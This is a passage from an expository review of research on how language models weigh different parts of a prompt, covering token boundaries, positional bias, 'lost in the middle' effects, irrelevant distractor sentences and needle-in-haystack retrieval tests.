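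English prompts that end with a complete word seldom have this problem, since tokenizers generally don't merge text across a space. Other kinds of text are more prone to it. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German compounds, the share ranges from 3% to 38%. In code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for every tokenizer they tested except Gemma's.

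To measure the effect, they asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the answer. In one version, that beginning ended at a word boundary (or after a punctuation mark) in the middle of a token. In the other, they cut it back to the nearest token boundary. These are some of the results:

| Model and text | Correct, token complete | Correct, token cut | Change in log-probability |
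|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | −7.49 |
| Qwen3-32B, German | 89.5% | 16.4% | −6.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 88.4% | 27.1% | −4.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 99.2% | 5.2% | −6.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B, code | 99.6% | 4.0% | −2.26 |

If these are natural logarithms, the correct continuation became about 1,800 times less likely for Qwen in Chinese, but only about 65 times less likely for Llama in German. The consistent thousandfold drop described in the paper's summary is therefore an overstatement. Gemma nearly always gave a wrong continuation, even though the probability of the correct token fell only about tenfold.

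In the model families where Xu and colleagues could compare several sizes, the larger models lost at least as much accuracy and probability as the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and so assign lower probability to impossible sequences. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how the models were trained.

One good remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, as long as its choice matches the removed text. With Qwen3-32B, this raised accuracy to 99.1% in Chinese and 94.1% in code, but only to 83.2% in German. Removing a single token does not always go back far enough. ByteSampler, which some of the same researchers developed, considers every valid sequence of tokens that covers the prompt. It reached 100% accuracy on all three kinds of text and needed, on average,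 about one extra run of the model or less.

The effect of an odd split depends on where it occurs. Xu and colleagues cite other studies in which models still understood prompt words split into unusual pieces, such as "cat" given letter by letter. But a split at the very end of a prompt directly affects which token the model chooses next. Chat systems mostly avoid this problem because they put special markers between the user's message and the reply.

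### When the right answer is improbable

Copying and decoding also become harder when the correct output is an unlikely piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 sentences in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the sentence says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. The probability of the input also affected accuracy, though generally less.

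Working through a problem in steps can reduce this weakness without removing it. Later models trained to reason at length do much better than GPT-4 at such tasks. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it made large gains but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

These experiments show that an unexpected word can have too little influence on the answer, although they did not measure influence by adding or removing a segment. When an encoded message contains an odd word, the letters determine exactly what the model should write, but the model can still write something more ordinary because it is much more probable.

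The wording of an instruction seems to matter in a similar way. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, compared different wordings of prompts for the same tasks. They measured how familiar each wording was to the model by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal of its $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(t_i)\right)$$

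An average surprisal of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, and an average of 4 gives about 55. Prompts with lower perplexity generally led to better performance, so unusual wording did not help the models follow an instruction. This is a correlation, and predictable prompts may also be clearer, which could explain the result. The result is consistent with the finding that surprising sentences prime their grammatical structure more strongly, because a prompt can have a large effect on the output and still make it worse.

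### The head start of common words

A model that knows nothing about the context should predict common words more often than rare ones. If $f(t)$ is the overall frequency of token $t$ and $c$ is the context, its log-probability is

$$\log p(t \mid c) = \log f(t) + \log\frac{p(t \mid c)}{f(t)}$$

The second term is the context's contribution. A token that occurs once per thousand tokens of text starts 6.9 ahead of one that occurs once per million, so the context's contribution must be 6.9 higher for the rarer token before the two are equally likely.

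Some parts of the model help produce this head start. In GPT-2, a fixed bias just before the logits largely follows token frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron can shift the whole output toward or away from common tokens without responding to any particular token in the prompt.

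The "rare token neurons" that some papers describe also act on the output. *Distributed Specialization* studied their part in predicting rare tokens and found no attention heads dedicated to supplying them. A neuron that helps a model write "digoxin" may do nothing when the model reads the word. To test whether it does, researchers would have to put a rare word in the prompt, switch the neuron off, and measure whether the word then changes the probabilities of other tokens less.

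## Why text near the end can weigh more

The unfinished word "processin" misleads a model because it is at the very end of the prompt, but text near the end can also have more influence when every word is complete. A model computes its prediction at the last position, and many models lower the attention scores of tokens farther from that position. Other features of the same models favour the beginning of the prompt. The recency effect (greater influence of text near the end of the prompt, whatever dates it mentions) therefore appears in only some tests.

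### The position that produces the next token

In "Greece is located on the continent of", the model computes its logits from the vector at "of" alone. "Greece" can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information about it to "of", directly or through the tokens in between. The token "of" doesn't need this transfer, because residual connections add each layer's output to its vector instead of replacing it.

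Grammar makes the last token even more important. Removing the final "of" changes the best next word from "Europe" to "of", while removing "located" probably leaves it as "Europe". A person continuing the text would respond to these changes in the same way, so a large effect from the last token doesn't mean that a model makes too little use of the rest of the prompt.

### Prompts that look like nonsense

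In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) measured the importance of the last token in prompts that no person would write. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia. For each continuation, an algorithm searched for a ten-token prompt that would make the model write exactly the same words, replacing one token at a time to make the continuation more probable. One such prompt contains "Phoenix" among several meaningless fragments and ends with "effectively". The model continues it with "making it the largest city in Arizona".

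The researchers shortened 208 such prompts, and the original passages, by deleting tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They also shuffled the tokens that remained. The last two rows give the overlap between the new continuation and the original one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Machine-made prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 10 | 39 |
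| Prompts that could be shortened | 73.2% | over 99.5% |
| Tokens removed, on average | 2.6 (from those shortened) | 23.8 |
| Overlap after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Overlap with the last token left in place | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In both kinds of prompt, the last token could almost never be removed without changing the continuation. Replacing it with any of the 10,000 most frequent tokens nearly always produced a very different continuation, while tokens further back were easier to replace. But shuffling the earlier tokens ruined the continuation even when the last token stayed in place.

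An earlier word could also determine what the continuation was about. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the model wrote "making it the largest city in Canada". "Effectively" presumably shaped how the sentence began, but the place came from "Toronto", a distinctive word several tokens earlier.

These results also count against the idea that surprising tokens always dominate. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the machine-made prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, so nearly every token should have been surprising. Yet about a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without any effect. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens, but only 24.1% of those that stayed. Unlike the pairs within the prompts, the pairs formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token were about as common as those in ordinary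 text.

Pythia may still use the 61% of a natural prompt (23.8 of 39 tokens) that could be deleted. As with compressed prompts, the remaining words may supply what was deleted. The continuations also averaged only about eight tokens, and a longer one might have depended on more of the prompt. The results vary by model, too. For an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, another open model, only 27% of the machine-made prompts could be shortened. When the researchers shuffled that model's natural prompts, leaving the last token in place made no significant difference.

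### A penalty for distance

The advantage of the last token does not explain why a whole sentence near the end might have more influence than one near the start. One possible reason is positional encoding, the method by which a transformer represents the order of its tokens. ALiBi, which BLOOM and some other older open models use, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance:

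$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m(i-j)$$

The first term is the usual match between query and key, here called the content score. The second is the distance in tokens multiplied by a fixed slope $m$.

Suppose the slope is 0.1 and two tokens have the same content score, but one is 20 places further back. The more distant token's total score is 2 lower, so it gets $e^{-2}$ times the attention weight of the nearer one, or about one seventh. If its content score were 2 points higher, the two would get equal weight. A word that stands out can therefore make up for being further back, but only if whatever makes it stand out also raises its content score. Rarity does this in heads like those Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2, but not in a head that responds only to meaning.

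The lead a token needs soon becomes very large as its distance grows. Without a penalty, a token at any distance needs a lead of 6.9 to get half of a head's attention among 1,000 tokens. With a slope of 0.1, and equal content scores for all the other tokens, it needs a lead of 4.3 at 20 places back, 12.4 at 100 and 102 at 1,000. The highest scores that Kamoda and colleagues calculated in GPT-2 were around 16, so a head with this slope could hardly use anything more than a few hundred tokens away. ALiBi gives heads different slopes, and those with gentler slopes can attend to tokens further back.

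Most newer open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary positional encoding (RoPE) instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a single pair, the score before the division by $\sqrt{d}$ is

$$s_{ij} = |q_i|\,|k_j|\cos\left(\phi + (i-j)\theta\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the query and the key before rotation, and $\theta$ is the rotation per token. In the slowest pairs, $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 of a radian. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyse these pairs because earlier work had found that models mostly rely on them. If a perfectly aligned query and key score 10 at distance zero, they score 9.95 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 5.4 at 10,000. The attention weight, relative to an equal match nearby, falls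 by about 5% in the first case and 99% in the second. Over 1,000 tokens, this is a tiny reduction compared with ALiBi's penalty of 100 at a slope of 0.1.

When a prompt contains labelled examples, models tend to favour the labels of the last ones. Zhao and colleagues described this recency bias in 2021 in *Calibrate Before Use*, along with a bias toward the most frequent label. Positional encoding explains at least part of the recency bias.

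*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) investigated the cause of recency bias by giving Llama-7B and GPT-J examples with the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar". It identified 12 attention heads that compare the new sentence with the examples and copy the label of those that match. Disabling these heads reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Removing only the effect of positional encoding from the heads reduced the recency bias by 17%.

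Most of the bias therefore remained. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that positional encoding also acts in earlier layers, where the last position may take in more information from nearby examples than from distant ones. Changing only the later heads would leave that difference in place.

### Why the beginning has more paths

A causal mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens, so every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. Wu and colleagues show that this asymmetry grows from layer to layer.

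Consider a prompt with four tokens, in which each position divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can read. After one layer, the vector at the second position is half first token and half second token. The vector at the third is a mixture of three tokens, and the vector at the fourth is a mixture of four. In the next layer, the last position again reads all four vectors equally, and every one of them now contains some of the first token. The first token's share at the last position is

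$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52$$

The last token's share is only a quarter of a quarter, or about 0.06. The final column below shows what happens if each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention, as a simple residual connection might:

| Token | One layer, attention only | Two layers, attention only | Two layers, half residual |
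|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 52% | 26% |
| Second | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| Third | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| Last | 25% | 6% | 39% |

Wu and colleagues prove that in models without residual connections, the first token's share of accumulated attention approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within certain bounds. Accumulated attention can overstate the first token's influence when that token is an attention sink.

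A distance penalty counteracts this drift toward the start. With a slope of $m$ and $t$ layers, and ignoring differences in content, the token with the most accumulated attention lies about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^{m} - 1}$$

places back. In a model with 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens for a slope of 0.1 and about 50 for a slope of 0.5. In a single layer, the nearest token would always have the highest weight. Extra layers move the peak further back because a distant token can reach the last position by many routes through the tokens in between.

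Wu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small attention networks to read eight labelled items and then label a further item. In the training data, the correct answer was equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks still favoured the earlier items more, with or without positional encoding. A distance penalty and RoPE both reduced this preference, but the distance penalty reduced it more.

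### What keeps the last token influential

Measurements show that the last token has more influence in a deep model than the very small amount it would have if attention alone carried information forward. The residual connection may explain this, since it raises the last token's share from 6% to 39% in the final column of the table. The first token still has a larger share than the two in the middle, so the shares form a U.

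The size of this effect depends on the fraction $\alpha$ of each layer's output that comes from attention. If $\alpha$ is the same in all $H$ layers, the last position keeps at least $(1-\alpha)^H$ of its original content. With 24 layers, this minimum is 29% when $\alpha$ is 0.05, 0.5% when $\alpha$ is 0.2, and less than one ten-millionth when $\alpha$ is 0.5. With the wrong value of $\alpha$, a theory can therefore predict almost no recency effect or a very strong one.

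Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured this fraction layer by layer in models with up to 176 billion parameters and used the results to predict how influence is spread over the positions of a prompt. For the models with ALiBi, they used only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured fractions, without using the content of the text.

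They compared these predictions with the output's measured sensitivity to each token. For each token, they calculated how much a small change in its initial vector would change the probability of the model's preferred next token, then averaged the results over many texts (in the main test, 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens each). The measured profiles were often U-shaped. To turn the predicted profile into the measured one, influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the prompt's length. The average was 62% for a prediction without residual connections, and 60% for one that assumed every layer takes half of its content from attention. All three figures are averaged over 30 combinations of models and datasets.

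They also directly changed the strength of the attention part in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether influence would move toward the start or the end. This is better evidence of cause than a similar-looking curve.

These profiles are a poor guide to the influence of any single rare or distinctive word. If such words occur at different places in different texts, averaging spreads their extra influence over all positions and hides it. The results show that a model's structure largely explains the general effect of position, but a particular word can still have far more influence than its neighbours.

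### Built in or learned?

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found the same U-shape in an untrained model. He gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how sensitive the vector at the last position was to each of 2,048 input tokens. Tokens at both ends had much more influence than those in the middle, and the profile was practically the same with and without RoPE. RoPE's small effect makes sense because an untrained model's queries and keys point in random directions, so rotating them, as RoPE does, doesn't make them match any better or worse on average.

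Chowdhury also derived a formula for how influence is distributed in such a model. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, its influence without residual connections, relative to an even spread, is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With four layers, this gives 16 for a token 1% of the way through the prompt, 0.06 for one in the middle and 0.0002 for one 90% of the way through. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token.

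That peak covers only one token, so it is too narrow to explain most recency effects, which involve the last paragraph or example. Chowdhury found that in the trained version of the same model, roughly the last 10% to 15% of the prompt had greater influence. Training therefore seems to have spread the advantage beyond a single token.

Training also widened the gap between the most and least influential positions, from about a hundredfold to about a thousandfold. Chowdhury treats this as a sign that ordinary training fails to overcome the weak influence of the middle positions. But nearby words usually predict the next word better than distant ones, so the gap could have widened partly because the model learned to predict better. He also notes that he measured sensitivity, which does not directly show how well a model retrieves facts.

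In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) argues that models learn the recency effect from text. He gave GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", a short passage about drinking coffee and going for a walk, and then the words "Paul has" to complete. The model recalled facts from the beginning and end of the list better than those in the middle, whether the facts concerned possessions, jobs or home cities.

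He then repeated the test with different sizes of Pythia. Every model recalled the beginning of the list better, but only some showed a recency effect, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, did not. Earlier versions of the same models, trained slightly differently, showed the recency effect much more consistently, except for the smallest. All the models had the same kind of positional encoding, so the encoding alone cannot produce the effect.

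Janik's second argument is less convincing. When he put repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" between the list and the question, GPT-J's recall improved as the gap grew, peaking at about ten repetitions. He takes this as evidence against a built-in bias toward nearby text. But if "Paul has" comes directly after a list of possessions, the model may well continue the list with a new item. The filler may help simply by marking the end of the list.

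Wu and colleagues trained small networks and found the U-shape only when the correct answer in the training data was always at the first or last position. Networks with RoPE or another positional encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning. The mask therefore makes primacy easier to learn, but learning recency seems to require a positional encoding and suitable training data.

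### Moving the answer

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues tested whether position affects a model's answers by placing the document with the answer at different points among other documents and counting how often the model answered correctly. According to Chowdhury's summary, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude followed a U-shaped curve, with a severe drop in the middle. This pattern is now usually called "lost in the middle," after the paper.

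*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) later tested longer inputs and found mainly a recency effect. Models answered questions about long lists of records from online services such as hotel booking and product search. At a length of 80,000 tokens, the researchers moved the record with the answer through eight positions, and the models tended to do better when it came later. Accuracy varied across positions by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral Large.

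Mistral Large also handled long inputs worst. Its accuracy fell by 91% when the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, compared with 7% for GPT-4o, so its strong recency effect may be part of a wider difficulty with long inputs. Neither model is current, so these figures may not be typical of newer ones.

How much of the context window a prompt fills may also matter. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts, and Veseli and colleagues report in a 2025 paper that positional biases shift as inputs approach this limit. A prompt of 80,000 tokens fills 80% of a 100,000-token window but only 8% of a million-token window, so two models given prompts of the same length may not be tested under the same conditions.

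Short lists can give a different result. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, adapted human memory experiments so that a model reads a list and then says whether certain items were on it. At the list lengths they tested, they did not find the U-shaped curve typical of people. The task may be part of the reason, because even people show a flatter curve when they only have to recognise items. Position can also make little difference if a model recognises nearly everything on a short list.

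Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that earlier verdicts affected a model's later ones about equally wherever they appeared in the conversation. In the main experiment, twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged code, online comments and meals after a conversation in which most of the earlier answers were "yes" or most were "no". The earlier answers moved the share of "no" verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. In a follow-up, the shift was about the same whether Temkit placed five one-sided turns at the start of a 50-turn conversation, placed them at the end, or spread them throughout.

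This seems to conflict with the bias toward the labels of the last examples, since both involve a series of earlier answers. But Temkit used full conversational turns, and the overall effect was small, so a modest difference between positions would be hard to detect. The task may also matter, because a model has to find a particular record to answer a question about one hotel, whereas a general tendency to say "no" can come from any earlier turn.

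### When content outweighs position

Janik's experiments with GPT-J show how much recall of a fact can depend on the text around it. He added details to the facts at positions 5, 10 and 15 in a list of 19. "Paul has a guitar", for example, became a sentence about an electric guitar that Paul plays in a local garage band. GPT-J recalled those facts clearly better, even though the question asked only what the person had. The details made the sentences more distinctive, but also longer, and some gave further clues to the object, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

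Competing information could also cancel the advantage of text near the end. When Janik added the occupations of the same ten people between the list and the question, GPT-J's recall fell sharply and the recency effect disappeared. Adding the colours of countries on a map instead reduced recall less, so distance alone did not explain the loss. The occupations did not contradict the original list, but they gave the model a second match for each name.

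Chowdhury found a similar effect of content in the middle of a prompt. He joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents without separators and measured the influence of each position in Qwen2. Influence rose sharply at the boundaries between excerpts in the trained model, but not in the untrained one. The model had evidently learned to react to a change of subject, or to the surprising words that come with it, even far from either end of the prompt.

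## Whether a short segment can dominate a long prompt

Two kinds of test seem to give conflicting evidence about how much a short passage influences a model's output. In a distraction test, researchers add a short passage that is irrelevant to the answer, and the model often gets the answer wrong. In a search test, they hide a short passage containing the answer in a long text, and the model often fails to use it.

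Both results make sense if a passage's influence depends less on its length than on how many words it shares with the question, how relevant it looks, and how much similar text competes with it. Few of the studies were designed to test this explanation. Most also did not vary rarity, surprisal and distinctive meaning separately, so what we can conclude from each study depends on the kind of passage it used.

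### One extra sentence in a school problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence, usually containing a number, to each of 100 school mathematics problems. In a problem about fairground tickets, for example, the sentence might give the distance someone rides to the bus station each day, which they counted as on topic, or someone's shoe size, which they counted as off topic. The person could be related to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's father") or have a new name ("Ada").

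Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95.0% of the original problems when it worked step by step, but only 72.4% of the altered versions. It solved just six of the 100 problems with every added sentence they tried. The type of sentence made a difference:

| Added sentence | Codex | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Off topic | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Name from the problem | 68.3% | 68.7% |
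| New name | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Number of very different size | 74.6% | 69.6% |

Off-topic sentences did less harm than on-topic ones in both models, although a sentence about shoe sizes stands out more from a fairground problem than one about a ride, and is probably more surprising. Apparent relevance therefore seems to have mattered more than distinctive meaning. Whether the added sentence shared a name with the problem made a difference in Codex but not in GPT-3.5. The sentences used mostly common words, so we can't draw conclusions about rarity from this test.

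The model could still solve nearly all the problems with the added sentence in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1% when Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. At least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7% of the problems.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used additions that look more relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the addition is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. With such additions, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini.

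The clause about small kiwis is neither rare nor distinctive. It probably has an effect because nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems that required subtraction. A few of their additions could also mislead a careful reader. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" several of each, and it is not obvious that the donation should be ignored. The study has no human results for comparison.

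Part of the drop in both studies might have occurred with any change to the problems. Shi and colleagues had chosen problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve as originally worded, so any rewording might have lowered the score. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst sets of problems that differed only in names and numbers. But a general sensitivity to changes would not explain why on-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones.

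### Cats, savings and a suggested answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to disregard an irrelevant sentence. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would still cause wrong answers. They had one model rewrite mathematics problems until another, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also got 114 of the rewritten problems wrong. From these, they took three endings that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

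They then added the endings to 225 problems. R1 normally got 1.5% wrong, but 4.5% when they counted a problem as wrong if any of the three endings produced an error. This tripling is weak evidence, because three endings give the model three chances to fail. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in three would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 0.044$$

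or 4.4%, even if the endings had no effect. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true figure without any effect is probably lower, but it is still the right comparison to make.

The results for single endings avoid this problem. R1's error rate was 1.7 times as high with the savings advice, 2.0 times as high with the suggested answer, and unchanged with the cat sentence. Yet the paper's summary cites the cat sentence as an example of an ending that more than doubles the chance of an error. In a smaller model trained on R1's output, the savings advice multiplied errors by 1.94, and the other two endings each multiplied them by 1.24. These ratios are all imprecise, because an error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only about three errors.

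The cat sentence is the most distinctive of the three endings because it has nothing to do with mathematics, though its words are common. It was not the most harmful ending for either model. The suggested answer, which harmed R1 the most, looks like a hint about the problem. All three endings came right after the question, so their position may have added to their effect.

The endings also made some responses longer. R1's response more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%. Responses to the same prompt vary in length anyway, so these percentages overstate the effect unless we subtract that variation.

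### Do newer models resist?

Larger tests on models from 2025 show that reasoning does not reliably protect a model from distraction. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks covering document questions, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. One was a random document, another was a random conversation, and the third was a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives the fall in average score for four of the seven models:

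| Model | Random document | Random conversation | Passage resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

The passages resembling the question did the most harm in all four models. They are the least distinctive of the three additions, because they fit the subject of the prompt. But the additions came from different sources, so they may also differ in length and style.

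These averages exaggerate some of the losses because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. In the last row, one tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled down the average. With an ordinary average of the same scores, the 80.6% fall becomes 45%, and Gemini's 38.3% becomes 29%.

The effect also varied greatly between tasks. With a passage resembling the question, Gemini's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%, but its score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-R1's score on the same mathematics problems fell much further than Gemini's, from 76.0% to 41.4%.

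Gemini's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with passages written to resemble the questions, but only to 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random conversations. Lee and colleagues claim that even random material can make a model misaligned, but they cite the fall to 60.5%, which did not come from random material.

Relevant-looking details also mislead models in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on school math problems when two irrelevant details that fitted the story were added. *DAGGER* (2026) builds its Bangla distractors from people and objects already in the problem, on the grounds that simple surface checks cannot filter them out.

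Some recent models are very resistant to another kind of clutter, irrelevant rules added to a logic problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests open models this way, keeping the length of the deduction fixed. Most models showed no clear loss of accuracy with 32 added rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, still answered every question correctly with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Reasoning models as a group did no better than others. The added rules were neither rare nor out of place among the other rules, and the amount of irrelevant text alone did not determine how much accuracy a model lost.

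High scores on long-context benchmarks do not guarantee such resistance either. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that synthetic training data improved an 80-billion-parameter model's scores on standard long-context tests, but irrelevant documents still cut its scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. The prompt contained four example questions with documents that supported the answers, followed by a fifth question with documents that did not. Because the examples set a pattern of finding the answer in the documents, some of the loss may come from the model following that pattern.

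Training on similar cases reduced that model's loss to 10%. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors improved results even on problems unlike those in training. Using synthetic problems, they also found that distractors affect both which steps a model chooses and how accurately it calculates. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for both identifying useful information and answering correctly, and its average score with question-like passages rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 31.5, and changing the prompt raised it only to 25.0.

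So newer models resist some distractors but not distraction in general. The tests differ too much to measure a trend from 2023 to 2026, and the strongest proprietary model tested is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) points out that average accuracy can also hide the effect. If an irrelevant sentence turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same even though 20 answers have changed.

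### An invented date

A few words can also change how a model ranks documents. Search systems sometimes use a language model to reorder their initial results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether invented publication dates would affect the new order. A preference for recent dates is separate from the recency effect, which concerns position in the prompt.

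For each of 129 queries, a model first reordered 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then put a date in front of each passage, starting with 1 January 1926 for the top passage and moving one year later with each passage, to 1 January 2025 for the last. The same model then reordered the dated list. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

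In the most extreme case, GPT-3.5-turbo moved one passage 95 places when it reordered a list, but the average move was between 1.8 and 5.3 places, depending on the model and the collection of queries. The mean year of the top ten rose by 0.8 years in the least affected case (Qwen2.5-72B) and by 4.78 years in the most affected (Llama-3-8B). If the dates had reversed the list completely, the mean would have risen by 90 years.

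Larger models generally changed their rankings less than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-4o moved passages by about 2 places on average, compared with almost 4 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

However, the design cannot separate a preference for new dates from ordinary instability. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into the top ten made that group newer. The second reordering also started from a different list than the first, which might have changed the result even without dates. Fang and colleagues do not report a second reordering without dates, which would have shown how much movement to expect.

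They also gave four of the models pairs of equally relevant passages. After a model had chosen one, they dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 25.2% of pairs and Qwen2.5-72B in 8.9%. Here too, the later date always went to the passage that the model had rejected, so every switch counted as a preference for newer text. Putting the same date on both passages would have shown how often the models switch when the dates don't differ.

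A date consists of common tokens, and every passage had one, so no date stood out merely by being there. Some dates may have been surprising, since few web pages date from 1926, but the study didn't measure surprisal. The most obvious advantage of a recent date is that it makes a passage seem more relevant. Newer pages are more useful for many searches, and a model could learn this from its training text. The experiment shows that a short label can affect a ranking, but not that rare or unexpected words do so.

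### Passages that models miss

In the simplest search test, a model must answer a question about an unrelated sentence placed in a long text, and the question uses nearly the same words as the sentence. Lee and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5 had near-perfect recall on such tests. A model can find the sentence by matching words, much as an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a token.

*NoLiMa*, by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removes this help. The hidden sentence might state that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The two share no important words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts, but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The hidden sentence contains the rare word "Semper" and does not belong to the surrounding story, but the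 model still did not use it reliably.

*Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) varies the length of the relevant passage and finds that shorter passages are harder for models to use. This is evidence against any claim that length does not matter. But a longer passage usually contains more words that match the question and more clues to the answer, so part of its advantage may come from these rather than from length itself.

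*Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested how well models find a sentence inserted into essays or research papers. In the essays, models found a sentence on an unrelated subject more easily than one that fit the surrounding text, but in the research papers the difference was small. Models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order, although an inserted sentence should be more conspicuous in a text that otherwise flows logically. These results do not support a general rule that models make more use of distinctive or surprising sentences.

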